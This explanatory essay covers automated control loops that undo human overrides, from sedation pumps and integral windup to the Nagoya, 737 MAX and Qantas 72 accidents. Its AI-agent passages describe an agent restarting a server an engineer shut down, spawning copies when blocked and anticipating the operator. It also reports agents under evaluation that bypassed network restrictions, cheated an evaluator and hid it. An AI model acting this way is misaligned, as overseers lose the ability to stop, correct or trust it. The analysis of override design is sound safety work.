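# Automated control loops that override human instructions, and how to design safe overrides

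## How a control loop responds to a person's instruction

A control loop is a system that repeatedly measures a state, compares it with a target and acts to reduce the difference. A thermostat does this with room temperature. A car's cruise control does it with speed, opening the throttle when a hill slows the car. Similar loops fly airliners, dose insulin and adjust the drugs that keep surgical patients unconscious. Some AI agents (programs that use an AI model to carry out a task in many steps) also act, check the result against the goal and try again.

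Engineers build control loops to hold a state steady against outside influences, and a person trying to change what the system does is physically one of those influences. The loop may carry out the person's action or cancel it, depending on how the action reaches the system. Both outcomes occur even in a device with one pump and one quantity to control.

### The parts of the loop

Suppose a device infuses a sedative into a patient's vein to hold the patient at a chosen level of sedation. A *sensor* estimates how sedated the patient is. The clinician enters a *set point*, the target level of sedation. A *control algorithm* subtracts the sensor's reading from the set point and uses the difference, called the *error*, to compute how much drug to give. The pump is the *actuator*, the part that acts on the patient. Any other influence on the patient's sedation is a *disturbance*, and the loop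 adjusts the dose to counteract it.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates machines like this as physiologic closed-loop controlled devices. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) defines one as a medical device that automatically adjusts or maintains a physiologic variable by delivering or removing energy or a substance, using feedback from a sensor that measures the patient. Insulin systems that follow blood glucose and ventilators that adjust oxygen to blood oxygen saturation both meet this definition. Disturbances can enter the system at various points, and those FDA lists include meals, patient movement and changes in other treatments.

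*Clinical evaluation of bispectral index‐guided closed‐loop infusion of propofol for preschool children* tested a device similar to the sedation pump. The device adjusted the anesthetic propofol for 59 children, while anesthesiologists adjusted it by hand for 60 others. Both aimed for a value of 50 on the bispectral index, which monitors compute from the brain's electrical activity. The device kept the children in the adequate range, 40 to 60, for a larger share of the time. It also changed the propofol rate more often than the anesthesiologists did. This frequency matters because a person may intervene only once, while the device keeps making corrections.

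A controller has two jobs, as *The dawn of physiological closed-loop ventilation* (von Platen, Pomprapa and colleagues, 2020) explains for machines that help patients breathe. It must follow the set point when someone changes it, and it must bring the patient back to the set point when a disturbance pushes the reading away. Clinicians seldom change the set point, so such a machine is mostly useful for rejecting disturbances. The review's examples of disturbances include worsening illness, a change in room temperature and disconnection. Disconnection produces the same reading whether the tube came loose or somebody pulled it off on purpose.

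### Integral action

The simplest useful algorithm makes the correction proportional to the present error. Because the correction shrinks along with the error, a lasting disturbance leaves a lasting error. On early controllers, an operator removed the remaining error by hand by adjusting a value called the reset. Engineers later automated this adjustment and called it automatic reset. It is now called *integral action*, and it keeps changing the output for as long as any error remains.

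The standard industrial algorithm combines three terms. With *e* for the error and *u* for the controller's output, it reads

*u* = *k*ₚ·*e* + *k*ᵢ·∫*e* d*t* + *k*_d·d*e*/d*t*

The proportional term responds to the present error, the integral term to the error accumulated so far, and the derivative term to the error's current rate of change. Their initials give the algorithm its name, PID. *Feedback Systems*, an engineering textbook (Åström and Murray, 2020), gives a short proof that a loop with an integral term can settle only where the error is zero. If the output and the error were both constant but the error were not zero, the accumulated error would keep growing and so the output would keep changing, which is a contradiction. The proof holds even if the process is nonlinear or changes over time, but it assumes that a resting point exists. A pump that has reached its maximum rate, for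 instance, may not have one.

Integral action is common. Åström and Murray report a survey of the controllers on more than 100 boiler-turbine units in Guangdong, China, where 94.4 percent had proportional and integral terms and another 3.7 percent had those and a derivative term. The textbook chapter *PID Control* describes integral action as always raising the output when the error is positive and always lowering it when the error is negative, "no matter how small the error is."

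### The same wish, entered at three points

A hypothetical example ignores the body's delays, so the measured effect equals the delivered dose. The set point is 10, and the controller adds half of the error to its output at each step. The device starts in a steady state, with output and effect both at 10.

A nurse judges that the patient is too deeply sedated and wants an effect of 6. She cuts delivery by 4 downstream of the controller, for example with a valve that diverts part of the flow. The effect falls to 6 at once. The error is now 4, so the controller adds 2 to its output. The pump sends out 12, the valve diverts 4, and the effect rises to 8. The next step adds 1, which raises the effect to 9. The step after that raises the output to 13.5 and the effect to 9.5. Each step undoes half of the remaining reduction in effect, so the effect approaches 10 and the output approaches 14, which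 is the set point plus the size of the cut.

The monitor now shows almost the same sedation as before she intervened. If she then opens the valve fully, perhaps because the valve seems to make no difference, all 13.5 reaches the patient, which is more than the patient was getting before she tried to reduce the dose. The loop will bring the effect down again over the following steps. A real device would have more trouble doing this because a pump can add drug but not remove it. Castañeda, Orozco-López and colleagues (2026) call this unilateral control in *Enhanced SynPID by Tracking Varying Targets Applied to General Anaesthesia*. After an overshoot, the controller can only reduce the infusion, to zero if necessary, and wait for the body to clear the excess.

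The result does not depend on the form of the cut. If the nurse uses a clamp to halve the flow, the output climbs toward 20 and the effect still returns to 10. The Stanford lecture notes *Integral action* state that neither a constant disturbance nor a change in how strongly the process responds to the controller has a lasting effect. Removing the integral term would help the nurse only partly. A purely proportional controller with the same resting output and a gain of 1 would let the effect settle at 8, undoing half of her original cut. With a gain of 4, it would settle at 9.2.

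If the nurse instead leaves the tubing alone and enters 6 as the new set point while the effect is 10, the error is minus 4 and the controller subtracts 2. The effect falls to 8, then 7, then 6.5, and continues toward 6. The same algorithm now helps the nurse, because it will counteract anything that pushes the effect back above 6.

Her third option is a switch that disconnects the pump from the controller. Its great advantage is that it stops delivery whatever the algorithm computes. But the effect falls to 0 when she wanted 6, and if the controller is still running, it calculates an error of 10 and adds 5 to its output at every step. The table shows the controller's output and the effect on the patient for each option.

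| | Delivery cut by 4 (output / effect) | Set point changed to 6 (output / effect) | Pump disconnected (output / effect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| At once | 10 / 6 | 10 / 10 | 10 / 0 |
| After 1 step | 12 / 8 | 8 / 8 | 15 / 0 |
| After 2 steps | 13 / 9 | 7 / 7 | 20 / 0 |
| After 3 steps | 13.5 / 9.5 | 6.5 / 6.5 | 25 / 0 |
| Effect at the moment she reverses the action | 13.5 | 6.5 | 25 |

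The last figure in the right-hand column is an extreme case of *windup*, in which the integral term keeps accumulating error while the actuator cannot respond. This can happen in any controller with integral action unless it is designed to prevent it. In *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*, Felippe, Dias and colleagues (2026) identify two situations in which windup can occur in systems that automatically dose vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure): when the pump is at its limit and when there is a gap in the sensor signal.

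A pump at its limit can also make a cancelled instruction seem to have half worked. Suppose the pump in the example cannot exceed 12. After the nurse's cut of 4, the effect climbs from 6 to 8 and stays there, so she may reasonably conclude that her valve has partly worked. Meanwhile, the controller's internal demand rises by 1 at every step. If she reopens the valve when the demand is 20, the pump runs at its maximum for another eight steps before the demand falls back to 12.

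Windup has an old and simple remedy. Åström and Murray describe a controller with a switch between automatic and manual. In the manual position, a person sets the delivery directly, so the nurse can set it to 6, and an extra feedback path makes the controller's output follow the manual value. When she switches back to automatic, the output starts from about 6, without a jump. But the set point is still 10 unless someone has also changed it, so the effect will climb back toward the level she objected to.

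### What the nurse can see, and how fast it happens

In the first case, the displayed effect is a poor guide to what the loop is doing, because it looks healthy at 9.5 while the controller's output shows that the loop has overcome the cut. FDA gives a related reason for recommending that devices display both the current and the past amounts delivered. A loop can stabilize a vital sign so well that the patient deteriorates without setting off the alarm that would otherwise have alerted the staff. FDA also wants devices to tell the user when delivery has stayed at its maximum for longer than expected without reaching the target, a warning that would have exposed the half-successful cut in the example. Among device hazards, FDA lists an actual delivery that differs from what the algorithm ordered, which is the mismatch a nurse creates by using a valve deliberately and for a good reason.

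The loop may not leave her much time to notice. Felippe and colleagues put the delay between a change in pressure and the effect of the corrective dose at 10 to 30 seconds for PID systems with a sensor in the artery, and at 2 to 4 minutes for systems with an inflating cuff. Clinicians who adjust the drugs by hand typically take more than two minutes to respond to a fall in pressure. A fast loop could therefore begin to undo a manual cut in the dose within half a minute. Slow loops carry risks too, because a controller that acts on stale readings can overcorrect and oscillate.

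### When something else writes the set point

The set point is the right place for an instruction, as in the example, only if no other part of the system overwrites it. The review *Physiological Closed-Loop Control (PCLC) Systems* (2019) describes two common designs for automated anesthesia. In one, the controller drives the pump directly. In the other, it continuously adjusts the target of a second controller, which sets the pump's rate. If the nurse enters 6 as the second controller's target, the first controller will replace her number at its next update. If the design lets her lock the second controller to a local target, the first can wind up, a case that *PID Control* mentions. Her instruction has to reach the outermost loop, the one whose target no other loop adjusts.

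Some controllers also change their own target. The one that Castañeda and colleagues tested, so far only on simulated patients, aims at a fixed value while the reading stays within a permitted range. If the reading leaves that range, the controller aims at the opposite limit, which enlarges the error and strengthens the correction. Under this rule, an intervention large enough to push the patient out of range would trigger a disproportionately strong correction. FDA asks manufacturers to state whether the device will determine the target and to consider whether patients will be able to change it, two design choices that largely determine who can instruct the device.

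In all three routes, the nurse wants the same thing and the loop corrects errors by the same rule. Whether the loop carries out her instruction or cancels it depends on where the instruction enters. The device needs only a subtraction and a running total to cancel it, with no representation of a nurse or a refusal and no intention to disobey.

### Override, objection and stop

An *override* is a human action that replaces or cancels what the automation would otherwise do. The new set point and the switch are both overrides. The diverted flow is only an attempted override, because after three steps the loop has undone seven-eighths of it. Felippe and colleagues want studies of these devices to report how often clinicians override them and why. This would be a clear improvement on current practice, but a count of takeovers alone would miss failed attempts, such as turning a valve to no effect.

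An *objection* is a person's expressed refusal of an action, whether or not it has any effect on the system. A patient who says "no more" has objected, but a sedation sensor does not detect the words, so the dose stays as it is until somebody acts on them by changing a set point or using a switch. If the patient pulls away instead, the device may well register the movement, which the FDA counts as a disturbance.

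A *stop* is an override that ends the automation's power to act until a person restores it. It differs from a fallback mode, which a device enters when it detects a fault of its own. A stop does not determine what should happen next, and giving no drug may be wrong for a sedated patient in the middle of an operation. That is one reason for keeping a competent person nearby. In *Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium*, an anesthesiologist continually monitored each patient for over- and underdosing while the machine delivered all three drugs.

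### An AI agent that checks and retries

An AI agent might have the task of keeping a company's web server running. It checks the server every few minutes and restarts it if it is down. If an engineer shuts the server off by hand to investigate a fault, the agent finds it down at the next check and restarts it. The shutdown enters the loop as a disturbance, as the nurse's valve did. The engineer could instead change the task ("leave the server off until Friday"), which corresponds to a new set point, or withdraw the agent's access, which corresponds to disconnecting the pump. A jump on release can also occur. If the engineer blocks restarts and the agent responds by launching copies on other machines, the company may have several servers running instead of one when the engineer lifts the block.

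Like a control loop, an agent can undo what a person did simply by checking and retrying, without any intention to override them. However, the mathematics of control loops does not carry over to agents, so there is no proof that an agent's retries will drive the error to zero, and an agent may well give up after a few attempts.

The analogy weakens in other ways too. An agent has no fixed set point, because its goal is usually text that the model interprets as it works. This can help the engineer, since an agent that reads her maintenance notice may treat the shutdown as an instruction, which an infusion pump cannot do. But the agent may instead treat the notice as a minor obstacle to its original goal. An agent also tends to have many actuators. The pump reaches the patient through one line, so closing that line stops the infusion. An agent with a command line, a browser and several accounts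 may have other routes to the same result, so a disconnection has to cover all of them.

The largest difference is that an agent can have a model of its operator. The controller in the example responds to a deviation only after it occurs, and its rules stay the same however often the nurse intervenes (a controller that changes itself could learn to compensate in advance). An AI model trained on human writing can predict that an engineer is likely to shut the server down, and can take that prediction into account before she acts. The agent could then cancel instructions in a way that is closer to strategy. Putting the switch in a better place would not fully solve this problem, because the agent's choices could affect whether anyone gets to use the switch.

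## What it means to lose the override, with cases from aviation

The nurse who used a valve to cut the sedative failed because of where her instruction entered the loop. Instructions can fail in other ways, which need different fixes. For example, a pilot who has no time to reach a switch won't be helped by a second one, and if the switch doesn't work, making the alarm louder won't fix it.

### Five ways to lose an override

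In the simplest case there is *no channel*. A person wants the system to do something else, but she has no control, command or message that reaches the set point, the output or the power supply. The test is to take one action and trace how a person could change it in the mode the system is in at the time. A switch that works in one mode but not in another doesn't count as a channel in the second.

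An *ignored instruction* reaches the part of the system that computes the output but doesn't change the output. Testing for this requires a record showing that the signal arrived and a comparison, usually in a simulator, of runs with and without the instruction. If the output is the same in both runs, the system ignored the instruction.

An *undone instruction* is one that the system carries out and the loop then reverses. A person can test for this by acting once and letting go. If the state moves the right way and then returns without any new human decision, the loop has undone the override. Checking the state while the person is still pushing proves little, since people can hold many loops away from their targets by force. A pilot did this with a Boeing 747 in Tahiti in 1993. The automatic flight system began a go-around, in which an aircraft abandons its landing and climbs away, but the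 pilot held the throttles back by hand and landed anyway. One lever slipped from his grip and moved to full thrust, and the aircraft veered off the runway into a lagoon, with four minor injuries. FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R* describes this accident alongside the Nagoya crash discussed below.

A *late override* has a working channel that the person cannot use before the harm occurs. She needs

*t*(notice) + *t*(identify) + *t*(act) + *t*(respond) < *t*(harm)

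where the terms on the left are the times it takes her to notice the problem, to work out which control to use and to operate it, and the time the system takes to respond. Physical strength belongs in the third term, because a control that nobody can move takes forever to operate.

The remaining failure is an *altered will*. Every control works, but the system's own action has weakened or removed the person's wish to use them, as a sedative can. The test is to compare the person's present attitude with a judgment she formed outside the system's influence, such as what she asked for beforehand or says after the influence has worn off. This is the least certain of the tests, because people also change their minds for good reasons. Missing information is a separate problem, because a pilot who does not know that the autopilot is raising the nose still wants to descend. None of the accidents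 below involves an altered will.

### Refusals and breakdowns

A system can reject an instruction without depriving its operator of the override. The rejection is justified if somebody with authority over the system set the rule in advance, the facts that trigger the rule are true, the system alerts the operator to the rejection, and the rejection ends when those facts change. The operator should also have some way to contest it, possibly through another person. If the facts are wrong, the rejection is unjustified even when every other condition is met. For example, a rule against stalling the aircraft is good, but it does not justify pushing the nose down when the aircraft is nowhere near a stall.

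When a person loses the override, the automated loop is still moving the system toward the loop's target. In a breakdown, neither the person's actions nor the loop's have their usual effect, so there is nothing left to override. Disconnecting the automation is the right response to a lost override, but it may do nothing for an aircraft that has already stalled.

In February 1991, the crew of an Airbus A310 over Moscow pushed against an autopilot that was flying a go-around. The push eventually disconnected the autopilot, but by then it had trimmed the aircraft far nose-up. The aircraft pitched up to about 88 degrees, slowed to 30 knots, and went through four cycles of stalling, diving and climbing. According to the FAA, the crew believed throughout that the autopilot was still engaged. They recovered partly because they unintentionally activated the nose-down trim.

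### The UN panel's definition

"Loss of control" is used more broadly in AI policy. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) is a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established. The brief it accompanies treats control of an autonomous AI system as lost once people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" it, and examines an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

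Because of the word "reliably", this definition covers a system's behavior over time, while each of the five failures concerns a single instruction. One late override does not show that people cannot reliably stop a system, and a system that has obeyed every instruction so far may still meet the definition if its obedience depends on luck. The definition also leaves out the mechanism, which suits a panel describing a risk to governments, but an engineer needs to know why people could not stop a system to know what to fix.

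The two also cover different cases. A breakdown meets the panel's definition, because nobody can direct a system that is out of everyone's control. Read literally, the definition also covers a system that reliably refuses a harmful instruction, unless someone else can still direct or stop it. It may not cover an altered will. If a system has persuaded everyone not to press a working stop button, humans can still stop it in the ordinary sense of "can". This gap seems the most serious one for AI systems that talk to their operators.

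The panel's case fits several of the five categories. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* that the agents bypassed network restrictions, communicated across runs meant to be separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. Where an agent broke a restriction in its instructions, the instruction was ignored. Concealment produces late overrides because people take longer to notice the problem. The Hindustan Times reports that Hugging Face's production systems were compromised from July 11 to 13 and that OpenAI detected suspicious internal activity on July 19. People did eventually stop the agents, but the panel doesn't regard this as assurance that they could stop more capable ones.

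The same newspaper describes loss-of-control incidents as actions outside a system's rules or oversight that operators find difficult to stop, steer or reverse. "Difficult" is a weaker condition than "cannot reliably", but including reversal is useful because the effects of an automatic action on an aircraft can persist after the automation has stopped, as happened at Nagoya.

### China Airlines 140

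On April 26, 1994, the first officer of an Airbus A300 with 271 people aboard was flying by hand on a night approach to Nagoya, Japan. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) gives the sequence of events to the second.

At 20:14:05 local time, at about 1,070 feet, the first officer accidentally triggered the go-around lever. Thrust increased and the aircraft leveled off above its descent path. The captain told him to disengage the mode and get back down, so he pushed the control column forward. Thirteen seconds after he triggered the lever, the crew engaged both autopilots, though the cockpit recording contains no clear statement that they intended to. The go-around mode was still active, so the autopilots began to make the aircraft climb.

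The autopilot compared the aircraft's path with the path of a go-around, so it registered the first officer's push on the column as a deviation. Two surfaces on the tail control an airliner's pitch. The column moves the elevator, a hinged flap at the back of the horizontal stabilizer. The autopilot could also tilt, or trim, the whole stabilizer, which has about three times the elevator's area. While the first officer moved the elevator nose-down, the autopilot trimmed the stabilizer from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees nose-up, close to its limit, in about 18 seconds. For a while the effects of the two surfaces cancelled out, so the approach still looked nearly normal.

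On this aircraft, a push of more than 15 kilograms on the column disconnected the autopilot in every mode except landing and go-around. In those modes, the pilot could overpower the autopilot's control of the elevator, but force on the column would not stop it from trimming. According to the operating manual, the designers meant this arrangement to protect pilots against abnormal autopilot behavior. The manual also warned that the autopilot would trim against a pilot who opposed it.

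The push was therefore an undone instruction, for the same reason as the nurse's valve, and an ignored request to disconnect. The first officer also tried the trim switch on his control column, but he had no channel there because the autopilot blocked the switch while it was engaged. The crew had other channels that did work. They could have disconnected the autopilot directly, selected any other mode except landing, or turned the trim wheel by hand, which would have disconnected the automatic trim. But nothing alerted them that they needed to. The sound that normally accompanies a moving stabilizer was off by design while the autopilot was engaged, and the trim indicators were outside the pilots' line of sight in a dark cockpit.

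The autopilot disengaged after about 30 seconds, at about 700 feet, but the stabilizer stayed where it was. This resembles windup in a controller, where the accumulated correction remains after the controller is disconnected, except that here the correction was the position of a physical surface the size of a small wing. The aircraft had slowed, so a stall protection called alpha floor automatically increased the thrust. This made things worse because the engines hang below the wings, so more thrust also pushes the nose up.

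The captain took over at about 510 feet and pushed the column nearly to its limit, but could not hold the nose down. He decided to go around after all, which added more thrust. The aircraft climbed steeply to about 1,730 feet, stalled and crashed 100 seconds after the first officer had touched the lever. Of the 271 people aboard, 264 died. The automation had first undone the crew's instructions, the crew then overrode it too late, and in the final seconds nobody was in control.

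The crew made serious mistakes. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's twelve causes include the first officer's continued pushing against a strong resisting force and poor coordination between the two pilots. It also lists the lack of any active warning and the manual's unclear descriptions. The design seems more important than the crew's mistakes in explaining the crash, because other crews had had the same problem. The FAA describes similar events in 1985 and 1989, besides the one over Moscow. Airbus had already developed a modification that let a 15-kilogram push disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode above 400 feet. It classed the change as "recommended" in June 1993, and China Airlines put it off until the computers next needed repair. Authorities made it mandatory after the crash.

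The commission went beyond the modification and recommended a disconnect that works at any altitude and in any phase of flight, protection against extreme trim, and warnings that alert pilots directly. It also wrote that training can prepare crews for such situations only up to a point, because people think less well under stress.

### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302

The automation responsible in the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a function most pilots had never heard of. MCAS trimmed the stabilizer nose-down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was high. A wing stalls if this angle grows too large. Boeing added MCAS to improve the aircraft's handling at high angles of attack. It acted only in manual flight with the flaps up, and it relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time.

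On October 29, 2018, Lion Air 610 took off from Jakarta with a left sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. As soon as the flaps were fully up, the automatic trim system, MCAS, ran nose-down for about ten seconds and moved the stabilizer setting from 6.1 units to 3.8. The pilots trimmed the other way for five seconds but got it back only to 4.7. The captain also called for the flaps again, which happened to switch MCAS off. Nearly three minutes later the flaps were up again and MCAS resumed. In Business Insider's timeline, MCAS pushed the nose down for two seconds, the captain trimmed it up for six, and MCAS acted six more times in the next two minutes.

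The pilots' trim switches stopped MCAS each time, but only temporarily (Fortune, 2018). Using the switches moved the stabilizer the way the pilots wanted, but it also rearmed MCAS. About five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS was ready to act again, and the faulty sensor still showed a high angle. Pulling back on the control column did not stop MCAS. On earlier 737s, a pull on the column interrupted automatic trim in the opposite direction, but Boeing had designed MCAS to bypass that cutoff.

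The pilots could have stopped the stabilizer's movement with a pair of cutout switches that disconnects its electric motor. The crew who flew the same aircraft the day before had used the switches to end the same problem, but their written report did not mention doing so. On the accident flight, the crew faced several simultaneous alerts and began the checklist for disagreeing airspeeds. Neither their manual nor their training mentioned MCAS, and they never identified the stabilizer as the problem. All 189 people aboard died. By the release test, this was an undone instruction, repeated many times. Measured against the cutout switches, it was a late override, because the pilots ran out of time before identifying the right control.

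Ethiopian Airlines 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, after its left angle-of-attack sensor failed shortly after takeoff. By then Boeing had told airlines about the cutout switches, and the crew used them. The switches worked as designed and cut off MCAS's access to the stabilizer, but they also disconnected the pilots' electric trim, which was their strongest means of moving it, and left them only a hand wheel. The aircraft was flying so fast, with its nose trimmed down, that air loads made the wheel too hard to turn. The crew switched the electric trim back on and made brief nose-up corrections. MCAS then activated again, and the aircraft dived into the ground.

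The accidents killed 346 people, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The agency made seven recommendations about how Boeing and regulators had assessed MCAS during design, including the assumptions about how pilots would recognize and respond to failures. Such assumptions in effect estimate the left side of the inequality above. If designers assume a trained pilot facing a single clear fault, the estimate will be too low for a real cockpit with several alarms going off.

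### How Boeing changed MCAS

FAA (2022) lists two emergency actions: an airworthiness directive after the Lion Air crash and an order of prohibition after the Ethiopian Airlines crash. The order grounded the aircraft in the United States until late 2020, when it returned to service with new flight control software that changed MCAS in three main ways.

MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does not activate if their readings differ by 5.5 degrees or more with the flaps up. Two sensors are enough to detect a disagreement but not to identify which sensor is right, so the software disables MCAS rather than relying on either one. This is acceptable only because pilots can fly the aircraft safely without MCAS.

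It also acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes high. A pilot's correction no longer rearms it, so an instruction to trim nose-up stays in force.

The third change limits MCAS so that it can never move the stabilizer too far for the pilots to counter by pulling on the column. This prevents MCAS from causing what happened at Nagoya, where the stabilizer overpowered the elevator.

The limits on repetition and authority matter more than the sensor comparison for keeping the override. Comparing sensors makes a false activation less likely but does nothing once one has started, and two sensors could in principle fail in the same direction. The limits work even if the data are wrong. They also make it less critical that pilots diagnose the problem quickly, because a crew that never works out what is happening can still keep the nose up by pulling back, which pilots do anyway.

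### Qantas 72

More sensors do not remove the problem. On October 7, 2008, Qantas 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore toward Perth when one of its three air data units began to send brief false spikes. The flight computers' software could handle a single spike by holding the last good value for 1.2 seconds, but the Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that it could not handle two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The computers used a false angle of attack, and the stall protections pushed the nose down.

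The autopilot was already off. The captain immediately pulled his sidestick back and at first felt no response. On this type of aircraft, the sidestick sends a signal to the computers, which move the elevator only within the limits of the protections. These protections also operate in manual flight, so disconnecting the autopilot does not turn them off. Like the nurse who enters a target into an inner loop, the captain was giving instructions that another part of the software could override.

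The aircraft did not respond to the captain's instruction for about two seconds, until the false command ended. A second, smaller dive followed less than three minutes later. The crew landed safely at Learmonth in Western Australia, but at least 110 passengers and nine crew members had been injured, twelve people seriously. Many were hurt when the first dive threw them against the ceiling, and any override would have come too late for the unbelted passengers. This does not count as a justified refusal, because the software was applying a sensible rule to false data.

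### When overruling the pilot saves lives

These accidents are a reason to let pilots always override the automation, but pilots also make mistakes and sometimes lose consciousness. Protections like those that failed on Qantas 72 exist because crews stall, overbank and fly into the ground in aircraft with no faults. An aircraft's envelope is the range of speeds and angles within which it can fly safely, and envelope protection blocks commands that would take the aircraft outside it.

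The clearest evidence comes from the US Air Force's F-16s, which carry an automatic ground collision avoidance system. It takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not reacted. In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the system rolled the diving aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive. The student would have died if the system had waited for the pilot's consent. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. This evidence is unusually good because in each case the recorded path led into the ground.

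The evidence from airliners is more mixed. When US Airways 1549 lost both engines over New York in 2009, the Airbus A320's protections allowed the captain to hold his sidestick back on the way down to the Hudson River without stalling. All 155 people aboard survived. US investigators also found that the same software had weakened his last nose-up commands just before the aircraft hit the water. Airbus reports far fewer fatal loss-of-control accidents for jets with envelope protection than for the generation before them. But those jets also differ in age, displays and crew training, and Airbus has an interest in the result.

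The F-16 system and MCAS both take the controls from a pilot, but under different conditions. The F-16 system acts at the last moment, for a few seconds, on a danger it can calculate from the terrain and the flight path, and the pilot can override it. The original MCAS acted repeatedly on data from one sensor, without alerting anyone. Letting automation overrule a person is reasonable under the first set of conditions and very hard to defend under the second.

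Designers still have to decide what a protection should do when its data become doubtful, and either choice can kill people. On Qantas 72, the protections stayed on while receiving false data. On Air France 447, in 2009, ice blocked the airspeed probes over the Atlantic and the computers switched the stall protection off, as designed. The pilot flying held the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people aboard died. Switching protections off sooner makes an accident like Qantas 72 less likely but one like Air France 447 more likely.

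## Medication adjusted against a patient's objection

Unlike the pilots in those accidents, who were operating the aircraft, a patient attached to an automatic drug pump often doesn't operate anything. Lenz explains in *Keeping the Patient in the Loop* (2022) that when a device controls a measurement of the body, the patient becomes part of the control loop. Clinicians can then become less involved in responding to changes in the patient's condition.

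In a hypothetical case, a man is under light sedation for a minor procedure. A machine adjusts his sedative to hold an index of brain activity at 75, where a higher number means he is more awake. The drug makes him feel sick and frightened, and he says "stop." The index is at 88, so the machine raises the dose. He says "stop" again, louder. Arguing makes him more alert, so the index rises to 92 and the machine raises the dose further.

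This thought experiment uses invented numbers. The outcome is worse than in the case of the nurse's valve, where the loop only restored the effect she had tried to reduce. Here the patient's objection increases the dose, because the sensor detects the alertness that comes with refusing but not the refusal. The drug may eventually also take away his wish to object.

The man has no way to give the machine instructions. Using a language model to transcribe his speech would give him one, but the machine could still fail to act on what he said. It might record "stop" as a sign of agitation, the condition it is meant to treat.

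A nurse could press pause for him, so his override depends on whether someone with access to the switch takes him seriously. Automation can make that less likely. The FDA warns manufacturers that people may believe automated information without checking it (automation bias) and may monitor a device less often because they trust it (complacency). A nurse who sees "undersedated" on the display may well interpret the man's protest as a sign of undersedation.

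### The argument for continuing

Someone could defend the machine as follows:

1. The system predicts the result of the treatment better than the patient does.
2. The objection may be a symptom.
3. Stopping the drug would harm the patient.
4. Therefore the system should continue.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the three premises, even when all of them are true of a real patient. They cover what is happening to the patient and what will happen next, but not what someone may do to him after he has refused. The argument needs a further premise, such as "whoever best predicts the outcome may treat a person who refuses." Medicine does not accept this premise for doctors, and even a surgeon who is right about a patient's appendix needs permission to take it out.

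### Does the system know better?

Insulin pumps provide good evidence for the first premise. *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Russell, Beck and Damiano, 2022) tested the iLet, a pump that sets every insulin dose automatically. The trial randomly assigned 219 people to the pump and 107 to their usual care plus a continuous glucose monitor. Participants were 6 to 79 years old, and 30 percent of the comparison group already used a partly automated pump.

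After 13 weeks, glycated hemoglobin, which reflects average blood glucose over the previous few months, had fallen from 7.9 to 7.3 percent in the iLet group and stayed at 7.7 percent in the comparison group. The adjusted difference was 0.5 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 0.3 to 0.6). The iLet group also spent about 2.6 more hours a day in the target glucose range, with no significant difference in time spent at very low glucose.

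Severe episodes of low blood glucose occurred 17.7 times per 100 participant-years with the iLet and 10.8 times without it. There were only 13 episodes, so chance could easily explain the difference (P = 0.39), but the trial could not rule out a real increase. Two of the investigators were employees and shareholders of Beta Bionics, which makes the pump.

These results support the first premise for blood glucose on average, but they are weaker support for overruling any particular person. Two children needed a prescription for additional long-acting insulin because their glucose stayed high while the pump was already giving the most its algorithms allowed. More importantly, the trial tested the pump only on people who had agreed to take part and could stop using it, as 19 people in the iLet group did before the end.

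A patient may also know something that the sensor doesn't measure. FDA asks manufacturers to identify cases where a clinician would assess the whole patient but the device will use a single variable. It also asks them to consider a drug's other effects, such as slowed breathing from opioids. The man who says "stop" because he feels sick is reporting one of those effects, so even a system designed only for medical accuracy should treat his objection as information.

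A woman near the end of her life may prefer some pain to a dose that leaves her too drowsy to talk to her children. Even if the system predicted both the pain and the drowsiness perfectly, its predictions would not show which is worse for her.

Even if software could learn to predict the patient's preferences too, a prediction that she would say yes is a poor reason to overrule her when she can still decide and has just said no. The prediction could help if she were unconscious. In law, a judgment about what a patient would have chosen is called *substituted judgment*, and it normally applies to people who have lost the ability to choose.

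### Is the objection a symptom?

Illness does cause some refusals. A patient with the delusion that the nurses are poisoners may refuse a drug because of it. But the second premise is only that the objection *may* be a symptom, which is true of almost any objection by a sick person. If that were enough to override a refusal, almost no patient could refuse. The premise is also one-sided, because an illness that can distort a refusal can also distort an agreement, but the argument covers only refusals.

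Medicine and law handle this problem with the concept of *decision-making capacity*, the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Clinicians usually ask whether the patient can understand the relevant information, appreciate that it applies to her, reason about the options and communicate a choice. The law presumes that an adult has capacity until somebody shows otherwise. Neither a psychiatric diagnosis nor a choice the doctor thinks is foolish is enough to show that a patient lacks capacity.

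The sedated man is a hard case because the drug may have impaired all four abilities. His brain index measures none of them, so he could have capacity at 92 and lack it at 75, or the reverse. Doubt about his capacity is a good reason to fetch someone who can assess it, but does not establish that he lacks it. A language model could ask him the four questions and record his answers for a clinician. It should not decide whether he has capacity, because the system whose dosing he objects to would then be deciding whether his objection counts.

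### Would stopping cause harm?

Stopping a medication when a patient objects can endanger the patient. A person with type 1 diabetes who goes without insulin for long enough becomes dangerously ill, and a patient whose blood pressure depends on an infusion may have only minutes if it stops.

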